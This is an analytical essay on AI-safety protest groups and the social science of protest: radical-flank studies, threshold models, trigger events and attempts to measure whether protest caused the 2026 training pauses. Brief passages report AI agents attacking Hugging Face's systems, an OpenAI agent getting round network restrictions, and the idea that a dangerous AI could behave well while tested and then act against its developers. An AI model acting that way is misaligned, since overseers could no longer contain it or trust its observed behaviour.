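*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about either moderate or extreme protests. The extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion or to Donald Trump. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported the cause itself less. Readers tended to see the tactics as immoral and to feel that the protesters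 were not people like them. This happened largely regardless of their politics or earlier views on the issue.

The researchers called it a dilemma because the same tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. A group that avoids them may protect its reputation but remain little known.

Radical tactics may affect support for other groups in the same movement differently. A movement's most extreme part can raise or lower support for its moderate part, which is called the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this effect, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, in either the animal rights or the climate movement, and a second group from the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed.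 When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. This design is more realistic than an experiment, but it has no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the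 protests, so something else that made people think about the climate that week could have contributed to the rise.

Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used actual votes to study the effect of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest was especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, because newspapers then wrote more about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted to crime and disorder. To estimate the effect of violence on the 1968 election, Wasow used rainfall in the days after the murder of Martin Luther King, since fewer people rioted where it rained. He concluded that violent protests had probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide the election. This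 method depends on the same assumption about rain as the Tea Party study.

| Study | What people reacted to | Whose support was measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Road blockades, vandalism and similar acts | The movement responsible, and its cause | Down |
| Simpson and colleagues | Radical tactics by one group | A separate, moderate group | Up |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Several days of motorway disruption | A separate, moderate group | Slightly up |
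| Wasow | Years of protest, some of it violent | Presidential candidates | Towards Democrats near nonviolent protests, towards Republicans after violent ones |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A driver stuck behind a blockade can think worse of the people blocking the road and better of a group that only writes letters. Feinberg and his colleagues measured the first reaction, and the two studies of radical flanks measured the second. Wasow's voters had to choose between a party that promised civil rights and a candidate who promised order, with no milder group on the ballot. He also studied unrest in which people died and whole streets burned, which frightened voters far more than a road closure would.

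How a blockade by one AI group affects the others therefore depends largely on whether the public can tell them apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, but few people know how PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race differ. If newspaper readers think the groups are one organisation, a blockade by one is likely to hurt the others, as in the experiments by Feinberg and his colleagues. PauseAI therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to stress that it is separate from Stop AI.

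None of the four studies measured whether a company changed its behaviour. A protest's popularity does not determine whether it worries executives, but losing public support seriously harms a campaign that needs votes in Congress.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its San Francisco offices after Stop AI warned that Sam Kirchner, whom it had just expelled, might be a danger to people at AI companies. Members of the group alleged that he had renounced nonviolence, but said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner missed a court date and disappeared. He was still missing in February 2026, when Morgan wrote about the group. His friends said he was overwhelmed by fear that AI would harm his sister.

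Prosecutors say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

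California's charges against him include two counts of attempted murder and carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over the explosive and an unregistered weapon. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. New details about his mental health also emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

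People could easily attribute more violence to the movement than the evidence supports. Two days after the attack, somebody fired a shot from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, and The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* contains no evidence that the shooting was related to AI.

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the firebombing. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. PauseAI forbids even peaceful lawbreaking, but it had to answer questions about attempted murder because the suspect had been active on its Discord chat server. The headline of The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him a likely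 follower of PauseAI. The attack made a moderate group look like the source of the problem, whereas extreme acts in the radical-flank experiments made moderates look reasonable by comparison.

The attack also fits Wasow's account of how violence draws attention away from protesters' demands. Federal prosecutors spoke of domestic terrorism, and reporters covered the weapon, the charges and the suspect's past. Hardly any of that coverage could help a reader decide whether companies should pause.

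### Keeping a movement peaceful

Groups have several ways to discourage violence, such as moderating online discussions, but none is reliable. In December 2025, the man later suspected of the attack wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI removed him after the attack. Bans can show members what a group won't accept, but they can't control what someone does offline.

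Stop AI expelled Kirchner and also reported him to the police. It has since taken advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, who encourage activists to look after one another so that despair does not build up unnoticed. At a vigil outside City Hall, Stop AI members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of AI company employees. Organisations that never protest have also had to police themselves. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with a newly hired public-engagement director in 2025 after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the risk.

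The message is harder to change. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, told fellow campaigners to stop predicting that AI might kill everyone by 2027. But people who expect extinction can't honestly keep quiet about it. Kaufmyn's compromise is to mention it alongside more immediate harms, so that the message is not "all doom". Campaigners can also explain why violence would fail even if the danger is real. An attack on one executive doesn't stop rival companies, and it makes legislators less willing to be seen with the people asking them for a treaty.

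### The dispute over breaking the law

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but they disagree about whether peaceful protesters should break the law. Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can win quickly when enough people cooperate, and its members believe that companies and politicians can ignore a lawful march. Supporters of direct action also point out that only a few companies build frontier models, whereas climate activists face a huge industry.

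Opponents of lawbreaking reply that experts broadly agree about carbon emissions but not about extinction from AI. A blockade might therefore convince people that AI safety is a fringe belief before most of them have heard the argument. It could also turn engineers against the campaigners who hope to recruit them. Stop AI has sometimes confronted potential allies. In 2025 one of its protesters took the stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker a murderer. Another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading scientist who has warned about the dangers of AI.

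The critics also worry that when many groups can act independently, one may do something that harms them all. Suppose a stunt would hurt the whole movement, and each of 20 groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A group can reduce the risk by consulting others first and taking it seriously if most of them object. But this could also stop a useful protest that most groups were too timid to support.

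PauseAI's rule protects its reputation with legislators and makes its marches safe for people who can't risk arrest, such as foreign students. But two of its most committed activists, Kirchner and Reichstadter, left because of the rule and started their own group. PauseAI could then criticise what they did but no longer tell them to stop.

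## Timing protest around events nobody can predict

Campaigners can choose their tactics and set a date months ahead, but they can't control when far more people will want to join them. Large protests often surprise even their organisers.

### How one person can change the size of a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Two rioters bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

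If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, which a pollster would hardly notice. Yet a newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the second.

Granovetter describes the process with an equation:

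*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd taking part at time *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. Participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. In the second square this happens at 1%, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

The model also applies to strikes. Granovetter expected teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds than those with tenure, because a few strikers are easy to punish. An AI researcher on a work visa would probably have a higher threshold than a colleague with citizenship and savings.

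Real people are less exact. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from the same bell curve. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, and the rest stalled. The researchers then let people occasionally act out of character:

probability of taking part = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.2 × (*T* − *L*))).

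*T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the share already taking part, both as percentages. In Granovetter's second square, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would now have a 45% chance of joining the lone rioter in the next round. With this much randomness, the groups of 100 all reached almost full participation within about 25 rounds, but groups of ten remained hard to predict.

Macy and Evtushenko conclude that leaders of a small group need to make sure its boldest members turn up, while leaders of a large group can concentrate on raising enthusiasm and wait. This is reasonable advice for a team of ten engineers considering a petition or a union considering a strike, but it comes from simulations, and neither article tested the model on a real crowd.

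### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds are even harder to observe when people conceal what they think. Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who despised their communist governments kept quiet in public, which made those governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear in 1989, each new protester made it safer for others to follow. Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans early in 1990, asking whether they had expected the revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said they had, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. People tend to exaggerate afterwards how predictable an event was, so even 5% may be too high.

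The Iranian revolution of 1979 was a similar surprise. Kuran (1989) notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah to fall, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a computer model of Kuran's theory also produced rare but sweeping political cascades.

The theory fits AI less well, because people in Britain and the United States can criticise AI without fear of the police. Da Rui and Fournes still think that much worry about AI stays private because people assume others don't share it. They compare this to picking a restaurant for a date. Someone who picks an empty restaurant takes all the blame if it disappoints, whereas the blame for a crowded one is shared with the crowd. A legislator who is the first to support a pause similarly risks being blamed alone.

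Employees of AI companies are probably more likely to hide their opinions, because they have shares to lose and some have signed contracts that forbid criticism. An outsider can't easily tell whether quiet employees are content or waiting for someone else to speak first.

### The Monday crowds in Leipzig

From the early 1980s, a small congregation met every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig to pray for peace, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there, some carrying banners demanding an open country. About 70,000 marched on 9 October. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the crowd passed 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

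Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. In her account, the demonstrations helped people learn how bad the regime was, since others had kept their experiences of it private. She thinks the demonstrations slowly died out because people had less to learn from them once this information was public.

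In related work, she argues that a protest's political effect depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations, and that people discount a crowd of extremists. By that reasoning, 200 nurses outside OpenAI might impress a legislator more than 400 people who have marched there before.

Expectations can also determine whether a protest happens at all. Lohmann's 1997 article gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must join for a revolt to succeed. Success is worth 1 to each person. Joining costs each of them a private amount, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person joins if this cost is below the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, because only then does one more person make the difference. If each person joins with probability *c*, then

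36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷ = *c*.

This equation has three solutions between 0 and 1: 0, about 3.6% and about 28%. Nobody joins in the first case, while the revolt succeeds about 0.5% of the time in the second and about 57% of the time in the third. The ten people want the same thing and have the same amount to lose in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another change.

Asking protesters afterwards what they had expected may not reveal what they believed at the time. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp surveyed people in Leipzig in 1990 and found that many believed their participation had mattered. Opp concluded that they had overestimated their chances. Lohmann objects that the revolution had already succeeded by then, and that people might have remembered being less confident if it had failed.

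### What the accident at Three Mile Island changed

A trigger event can restart a stalled protest by lowering people's thresholds. In Granovetter's second square, lowering every threshold above 0 by one would make two people ready to follow the first rioter, and all 100 would eventually join. Lowering only the thresholds above 50, even by 40, would still leave the first rioter alone. Frightening news can therefore make many people more willing to protest without producing a crowd, if nobody is yet willing to join the first protester.

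In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 150,000 people left the area. Tens of thousands marched against nuclear power in Washington in May, and nearly 200,000 attended a rally in New York that September. Edward Walsh, a sociologist who studied the surrounding communities, called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". He showed that an accident, as well as money and organisation, could lead people to protest after they had lived quietly beside the plant for years. Many of his colleagues thought that movements depended mainly on money and organisation, since people always have grievances.

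Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four local groups that formed in response to the accident. In two of the communities, people were less likely to join through established social networks. By contrast, Doug McAdam, whose research da Rui and Fournes cite, found that social ties mattered in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. A nearby accident may replace some of the encouragement that people otherwise get from friends.

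The residents could also join an existing national movement. In 1977 members of the Clamshell Alliance had tried to occupy the site of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and spent two weeks in custody, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). After Three Mile Island, newcomers could use the movement's speakers, slogans and arguments against nuclear power. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966, the United States had no such national movement, and little protest followed. But that accident was also much smaller and nobody had to evacuate, so the lack of a movement may not be why so few people protested.

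*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article by a member of Social Change Lab, argues that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. It mentions the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd, but these are famous cases that led to large protests, so they can't show how often an organised movement gains nothing from a shocking event.

National attention to Three Mile Island faded sooner than local anger. Opposition to nuclear power jumped in the polls after the accident and fell partway back within months. In a nonbinding 1982 vote, three nearby counties opposed restarting the plant's undamaged reactor by about two to one, but it restarted in 1985. Companies' decisions also affected local protests. Between 1960 and 1995, anti-nuclear activity fell after companies completed reactors and rose after they cancelled planned ones, because activists then saw a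 chance to win more.

### Why some disasters change laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls events such as Three Mile Island "focusing events". They are sudden and uncommon, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. His book *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

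Earthquakes led to more discussion of preventing damage than hurricanes did, because engineers and scientists already had proposals and kept promoting them. Hurricanes had no similar group of advocates, so members of Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in March 1989 broke a long deadlock over who should pay for spills. Environmental groups were already organised and Congress had been considering bills for years, but the resulting law took about 17 months to pass.

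An AI disaster could similarly help a bill that already exists, such as the Sanders-Casar proposal. If protesters haven't agreed on a demand, legislators might instead compensate victims or tighten computer security. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island likewise led to stricter safety rules, but American reactors kept running.

### What followed the shocks of 2026

The Stop the AI Race march took place on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked its systems. The attack was one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If alarming news reliably drew people to protests, the next marches should have been larger.

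They weren't, even leaving aside the small Thursday march in September. The table compares the group's three Saturday events.

| Saturday event in San Francisco | Reported turnout | Major news in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Nearly 200 | OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon |
| 11 July | 200 to 400 | The firebombing of Sam Altman's home |
| 14 November | About 150 | The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation |

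The October walkout is better evidence that trigger events help protests grow, because it reached about 50 cities in the month after Coxon resigned. But Irreplaceable had launched before he left, with paid organisers and large partners, and turnout in San Francisco was small.

Alarming news did seem to prompt people to do easier things. Many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app after the Pentagon deal, and people in London rushed to sign up after Coxon's resignation. Deleting an app takes a few seconds and carries no risk, so most people have a much lower threshold for it than for joining a march. Organisers could check whether the sign-ups led to anything more by counting how many of the people who signed up came to PauseAI's London march in late November.

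The low turnout in San Francisco could have several other explanations. The November event came four months after the attack and two months after the resignation, when many people had probably lost interest. Some may have chosen to protest at Anthropic instead, where more than 100 people demonstrated five days later. The demand had also changed from a conditional pause to a treaty between the United States and China, which a local crowd can do less to bring about. The attack and the resignation may still have raised turnout above what it would otherwise have been.

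Three Saturdays are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Even if the news had made no difference and every order of the three turnouts was equally likely, the November one would have been the smallest one time in three. The figures make it unlikely that these events set off a large and lasting surge in San Francisco. They provide little evidence about whether a disaster with many deaths would set one off, or whether the same news increased protest elsewhere.

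### Preparing, reacting or choosing a date

Da Rui and Fournes want to build an organisation before the next trigger event. They argue that a group won't have time to train organisers or agree on a demand during a sudden surge of participation. They call such a surge, which briefly makes political change possible, a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase they borrow from the writers Mark and Paul Engler.

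The size of this advantage depends on how often trigger events happen and how long they hold attention. If they happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one in a two-year period is 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 63%. If each event holds attention for two months and a new group takes a year to build, a group founded on the day of the event would be ready ten months after attention had faded, and would have to wait for another event.

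The table shows each group's chance of being ready for at least one opening within two years. A second column shows the same chance if trigger events were four times as common.

| When the group is built | 0.5 trigger events a year | 2 trigger events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Already ready today | 63% | 98% |
| Work starts today | 44% | 90% |
| Work starts after the first trigger event | 12% | 68% |

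A group that waits for the first trigger will probably miss its chance if triggers are rare, but loses much less by waiting if they are common. Judging by the news of 2026, there might be two or more triggers a year, but only if we count events that bring sign-ups without larger marches.

Keeping an organisation running between trigger events also costs money. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 over its first three years, or under $200,000 a year. If a trigger event happened every two years on average, staying ready for one would cost about $400,000 at that rate, and there would be a 14% chance that none happened within four years. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in their appeal that PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026, so they had a financial reason to stress the value of preparing.

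Members can lose interest or fall out while they wait for such an event. The Clamshell Alliance was well known two years before Three Mile Island, but *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* describes how disputes over consensus decisions and civil disobedience then led it to split. PauseAI tries to avoid this by letting national groups run their own local work as long as they follow a common charter and code of conduct. The central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the name. These rules can keep a group's message consistent, but they don't stop volunteers from losing interest if nothing happens for two years.

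Reacting quickly can work if organisers don't have to start from nothing. A loose network that can arrange a march in two weeks still has six weeks left of a two-month opening. Irreplaceable held its walkout 53 days after its launch because it could call on the members of unions and climate groups that others had spent years building. This saved it a year of recruiting.

Organisers can also plan protests around scheduled events. Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day its shares began trading, and Stop the AI Race rallied just before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Reporters were already covering both events, and volunteers could arrange travel and time off work. But a company can prepare too, and officials have often settled the main decisions before a summit begins. A share listing doesn't make anyone more afraid of AI, so it may bring out only people who were already willing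 to protest.

A regular protest combines some of these advantages. Leipzig residents who suddenly wanted to demonstrate in 1989 knew where to go on Monday without waiting for an announcement. If an AI group protested every month, a protest would always fall within a two-month opening after a trigger event, compared with two times out of three if it protested every three months. But if only 20 people came each month, everyone would see how few were willing to come.

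### The proposal to use AI accidents as warnings

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne propose relying on accidents more deliberately. They consider a lasting ban on dangerous research as one way humanity might avoid being destroyed by advanced AI, but argue that people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm. Safety work that prevents small accidents could therefore make a final catastrophe more likely, by removing the warnings that might have led to a ban. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support.

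Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this argument appealing but object to the strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the risk of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also doubt it would work. After a small accident, companies could say they had found a fault and would fix it. A very large accident might leave nobody able to stop the technology. The accident would have to be frightening enough to produce a ban without doing irreparable damage, and nobody can arrange one of the right size.

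There may also be no warning. A dangerous AI system could behave well during testing because it was not yet powerful enough to resist its developers, then act against them once it was. A plan that relied on smaller accidents happening first would fail in that case.

A simple calculation shows both the appeal of the accident strategy and its weakness. Suppose an accident kills 100 people but makes an effective ban 1 percentage point more likely, and the ban would reduce the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the accident would save 800,000 lives on average. But if it led governments to race to build military AI, making a ban 1 point less likely, another 800,000 people would die on average. The 100 deaths would be certain, but nobody can estimate the effect on a ban that precisely or even be sure of its direction.

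### Relying on unrest over jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using anger over job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions might demand an international ban on frontier research, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them. Companies could not easily dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. A ban meant to protect jobs would also protect people from losing control of AI, even if most of its supporters had never worried about that.

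This argument depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers will move to new ones, governments can offer concessions, and people who lose out may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This is a serious loss for young workers, but it is far from the broad shock Sterri and Skjelbred have in mind.

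They conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections or a basic income, because workers who suffer less may not mobilise. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it better than allowing accidents. Businesses are generally allowed to replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, and automation has made most people richer in the long run.

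That defence is weaker for campaigners than for businesses. A factory owner replaces workers to produce goods more cheaply, and the workers' distress is a side effect. Campaigners who opposed unemployment benefits to make people angrier would need that distress for their plan to work. They would also be asking for help from the people they had chosen not to protect.

Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that, in practice, a group can't convincingly organise workers against AI if it has done nothing to prevent automation. They suggest that some people could speed up automation while others built the coalition against it, but concede that the plan might defeat itself if it became public. Unions would have good reason to leave a coalition that had tried to put their members out of work.

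Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment could also leave some skilled people angry enough to misuse AI, help authoritarian politicians and increase tension between countries. An authoritarian government might be less willing to join the treaty that the campaign was meant to achieve. Even a successful labour movement might block AI safety research for fear that it would lead to more capable systems.

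### Hoping for harm, and waiting too long

A campaigner can prepare for a disaster without wanting one. Fire-safety advocates draft better building rules before a fatal fire and press for them afterwards, and they install smoke alarms in the meantime. An AI group can likewise write a bill and train volunteers while trying to prevent accidents. That differs from hiding a known fault, opposing a useful safeguard or letting people lose their jobs to draw a larger crowd. People who expect a disaster to prove them right may be tempted to do these things without admitting it, so a group could decide beforehand to report any danger it learns of.

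Even a movement that has prepared for a warning event may not get one in time. Suppose a system that nobody could control were three years away and warning events happened once every two years on average. There would be a 22% chance of no warning before the system arrived. If a law took 17 months to pass, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the warning would have to come in the first 19 months, and the chance of having none by then would be 45%. A treaty would probably take longer than a law.

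Job losses could also come too late, because companies can develop dangerous systems before businesses use them widely. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want to see profitable products before they pay for the next model, so automation should come before dangerous systems. But investors have already accepted years of losses, and companies can use new models for their own research before selling them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests and had not replaced any workers.

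Trigger events don't have to injure anyone. Coxon's posts about his resignation reached a huge audience, and Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament. Few resignations or solitary protests get that much attention, and campaigners can't predict which ones will. Still, an employee who published evidence of a dangerous test could alert people before the system harmed anyone outside the company, although the company might sue for breach of confidentiality.

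## Judging whether a campaign has had an effect

A company that pauses training a week after a march may be responding to the march or following a plan it made months earlier. The counterfactual effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so campaigners and their critics have to estimate it.

### How much protest adds to the odds

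Suppose a law had a 30% chance of passing without protest and a 40% chance with it. Protest added 10 percentage points, and it accounts for a quarter of the law's total probability:

(40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 25%.

If 100 countries were in this position, about 40 would pass the law with protest and about 30 would without it. Knowing both probabilities still wouldn't tell us which countries passed the law because of the protest. The ten extra laws are also a net figure. If protest annoyed legislators in five countries into dropping the law, it must have persuaded 15 others to pass it.

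If protest raises a law's chance of passing from 30% to 40%, it adds 10 percentage points, whether or not the law passes. When the law does pass, people often treat protest as having made it certain, which would credit protest with 70 points. But the law still had only a 40% chance, just as a coin that lands heads had only a 50% chance of doing so.

A campaign that loses may still have had an effect. For example, if it raised the chance of a treaty from 2% to 6%, a treaty would still be unlikely, but the attempt could have been worthwhile if the treaty mattered enough.

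### Estimates for past campaigns

The researcher Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests himself, estimated how many points protest added in a range of past cases.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's balloon flight | 30–60 |
| European halt on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20–40 |
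| German nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE balloon test | 10–30 |
| National bans in the 1970s on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison first defined these figures as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without protest. A commenter pointed out that this assumed the outcome was certain with protest, and so overstated the protesters' influence by an unknown amount. Harrison agreed and redefined the figures as the chance of the outcome with protest minus the chance without it. The entry for Kazakhstan therefore means that protest added between 5 and 15 percentage points to the chance of the outcome, not that it raised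 the chance from 5% to 15%.

The share of the credit that protest deserves depends on how likely the outcome was without it, as well as on how many percentage points it added. If protest added 40 points to the chance of the European halt, it would be responsible for 80% of the final chance if the increase was from 10% to 50%, but only 44% if it was from 50% to 90%.

Harrison gives protest more credit for Reagan's shift than for the treaties that followed. That makes sense, because the treaties needed further steps. If, for example, protest made the shift 30 percentage points more likely, and the shift made a treaty 30 points more likely, protest would have made a treaty only 9 points more likely (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

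These are one person's rough judgements. Harrison spent only two to five hours on most of the cases, though he studied the crops more closely. He also chose cases where somebody did restrain a technology, so their average can't predict how an AI campaign will do. Another commenter suspected a bias in the other direction, because people may forget a successful protest if they later come to think the technology would have failed anyway.

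Some effects are easier to express as a change in timing. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion brought forward Britain's promise of net-zero emissions by one to three years. For campaigners who want time to make AI safe, months of delay may be a more useful measure than the probability of a ban.

### Who caused the pauses of 2026?

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the whole industry to pace frontier AI development, and later that month OpenAI paused more training after one of its agents got round network restrictions. Marchers had been demanding a pause since the spring, but several other things could explain the companies' actions.

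| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | The attack on Hugging Face came weeks before the first pause, and OpenAI made resuming training in September depend on better safeguards | Incidents at a few companies don't fully explain a call for the whole industry to slow down |
| Employees | More than 1,200 signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned days before Amodei's essay | The signatories did not threaten to stop work |
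| Officials | They had already restricted some models that summer | President Trump opposed a slowdown |
| Commercial interest | Another break-in could bring lawsuits and scare off investors, and common rules would hold back rivals | Pauses delay products |
| Protest | Campaigners had asked the same companies for a pause | The pauses did not depend on rivals doing the same, as Stop the AI Race had asked |

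Security incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. If the break-ins alone gave the company a 90% chance of pausing in August, protest would account for only a tenth of the outcome even if it added the remaining 10 percentage points.

The commercial evidence is harder to interpret. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its share listing. Dropping a product costs money, but so would another break-in just before the company tried to sell shares, so the decision may have been commercial.

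Any effect of public pressure is most likely to show in Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its title is closer to that of the employees' petition than to any slogan from the marches. But chief executives had also signed the petition, and Sam Altman was already talking about pacing AI in July, so the language may have come from executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives another motive, that company leaders wanted regulation to catch up.

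The causes also overlap. If the marches encouraged employees to sign the petition, protest deserves part of the credit listed for employees in the table. Anyone who counts the petition as a protest will also find a larger effect than someone who counts only marches.

### What would show that protest mattered

Private records would be the best evidence. Historians of the nuclear freeze can cite what Reagan told his secretary of state. For 2026, the equivalent would be a message, ideally sent before the break-ins, in which an executive proposed a pause because of the protests. A public compliment to protesters would be much weaker evidence, because an executive might be polite whether or not the protests had changed anything.

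Comparing companies could also help, since the July march went to Google's offices too. Security incidents would be the better explanation for a pause if companies that had them paused whether or not they faced marches, while companies that faced marches but had no incidents kept training as usual. The details of a concession also matter, because a promise to pause if every major rival does the same would be stronger evidence of Stop the AI Race's influence than a two-week halt to fix security.

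Campaigners can produce better evidence by planning a comparison in advance. A group that wants to influence legislators could list 40 similar districts, choose 20 at random and organise only there. If six legislators in those districts later backed a pause, and four in the other 20 did, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. With so few districts, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the group would need hundreds of districts, or a much bigger effect, to be confident that its campaign had worked.

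### Which signs of progress to trust

The signs below run from strongest to weakest. Strong signs are close to what campaigners want and expensive for somebody to fake.

| Sign | How it can mislead | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A concession that names the demand | The company may drop it later | No firm promise of a conditional pause |
| A change of law | It may deal with a different problem | Dozens of local limits on data centres, but no federal limit on training |
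| A shift in a legislator's position | Words are cheap before a vote | Many Republican candidates backed away from unrestricted data-centre construction |
| More concern in repeated polls | News may have caused it | Rising worry about AI, though few voters put data centres first |
| Press coverage | It may be hostile or ignore the demand | Plenty for hunger strikes and arrests |
| Membership | People sign up and never return | London's turnout rose from a few dozen in 2025 to at least 300 in February |

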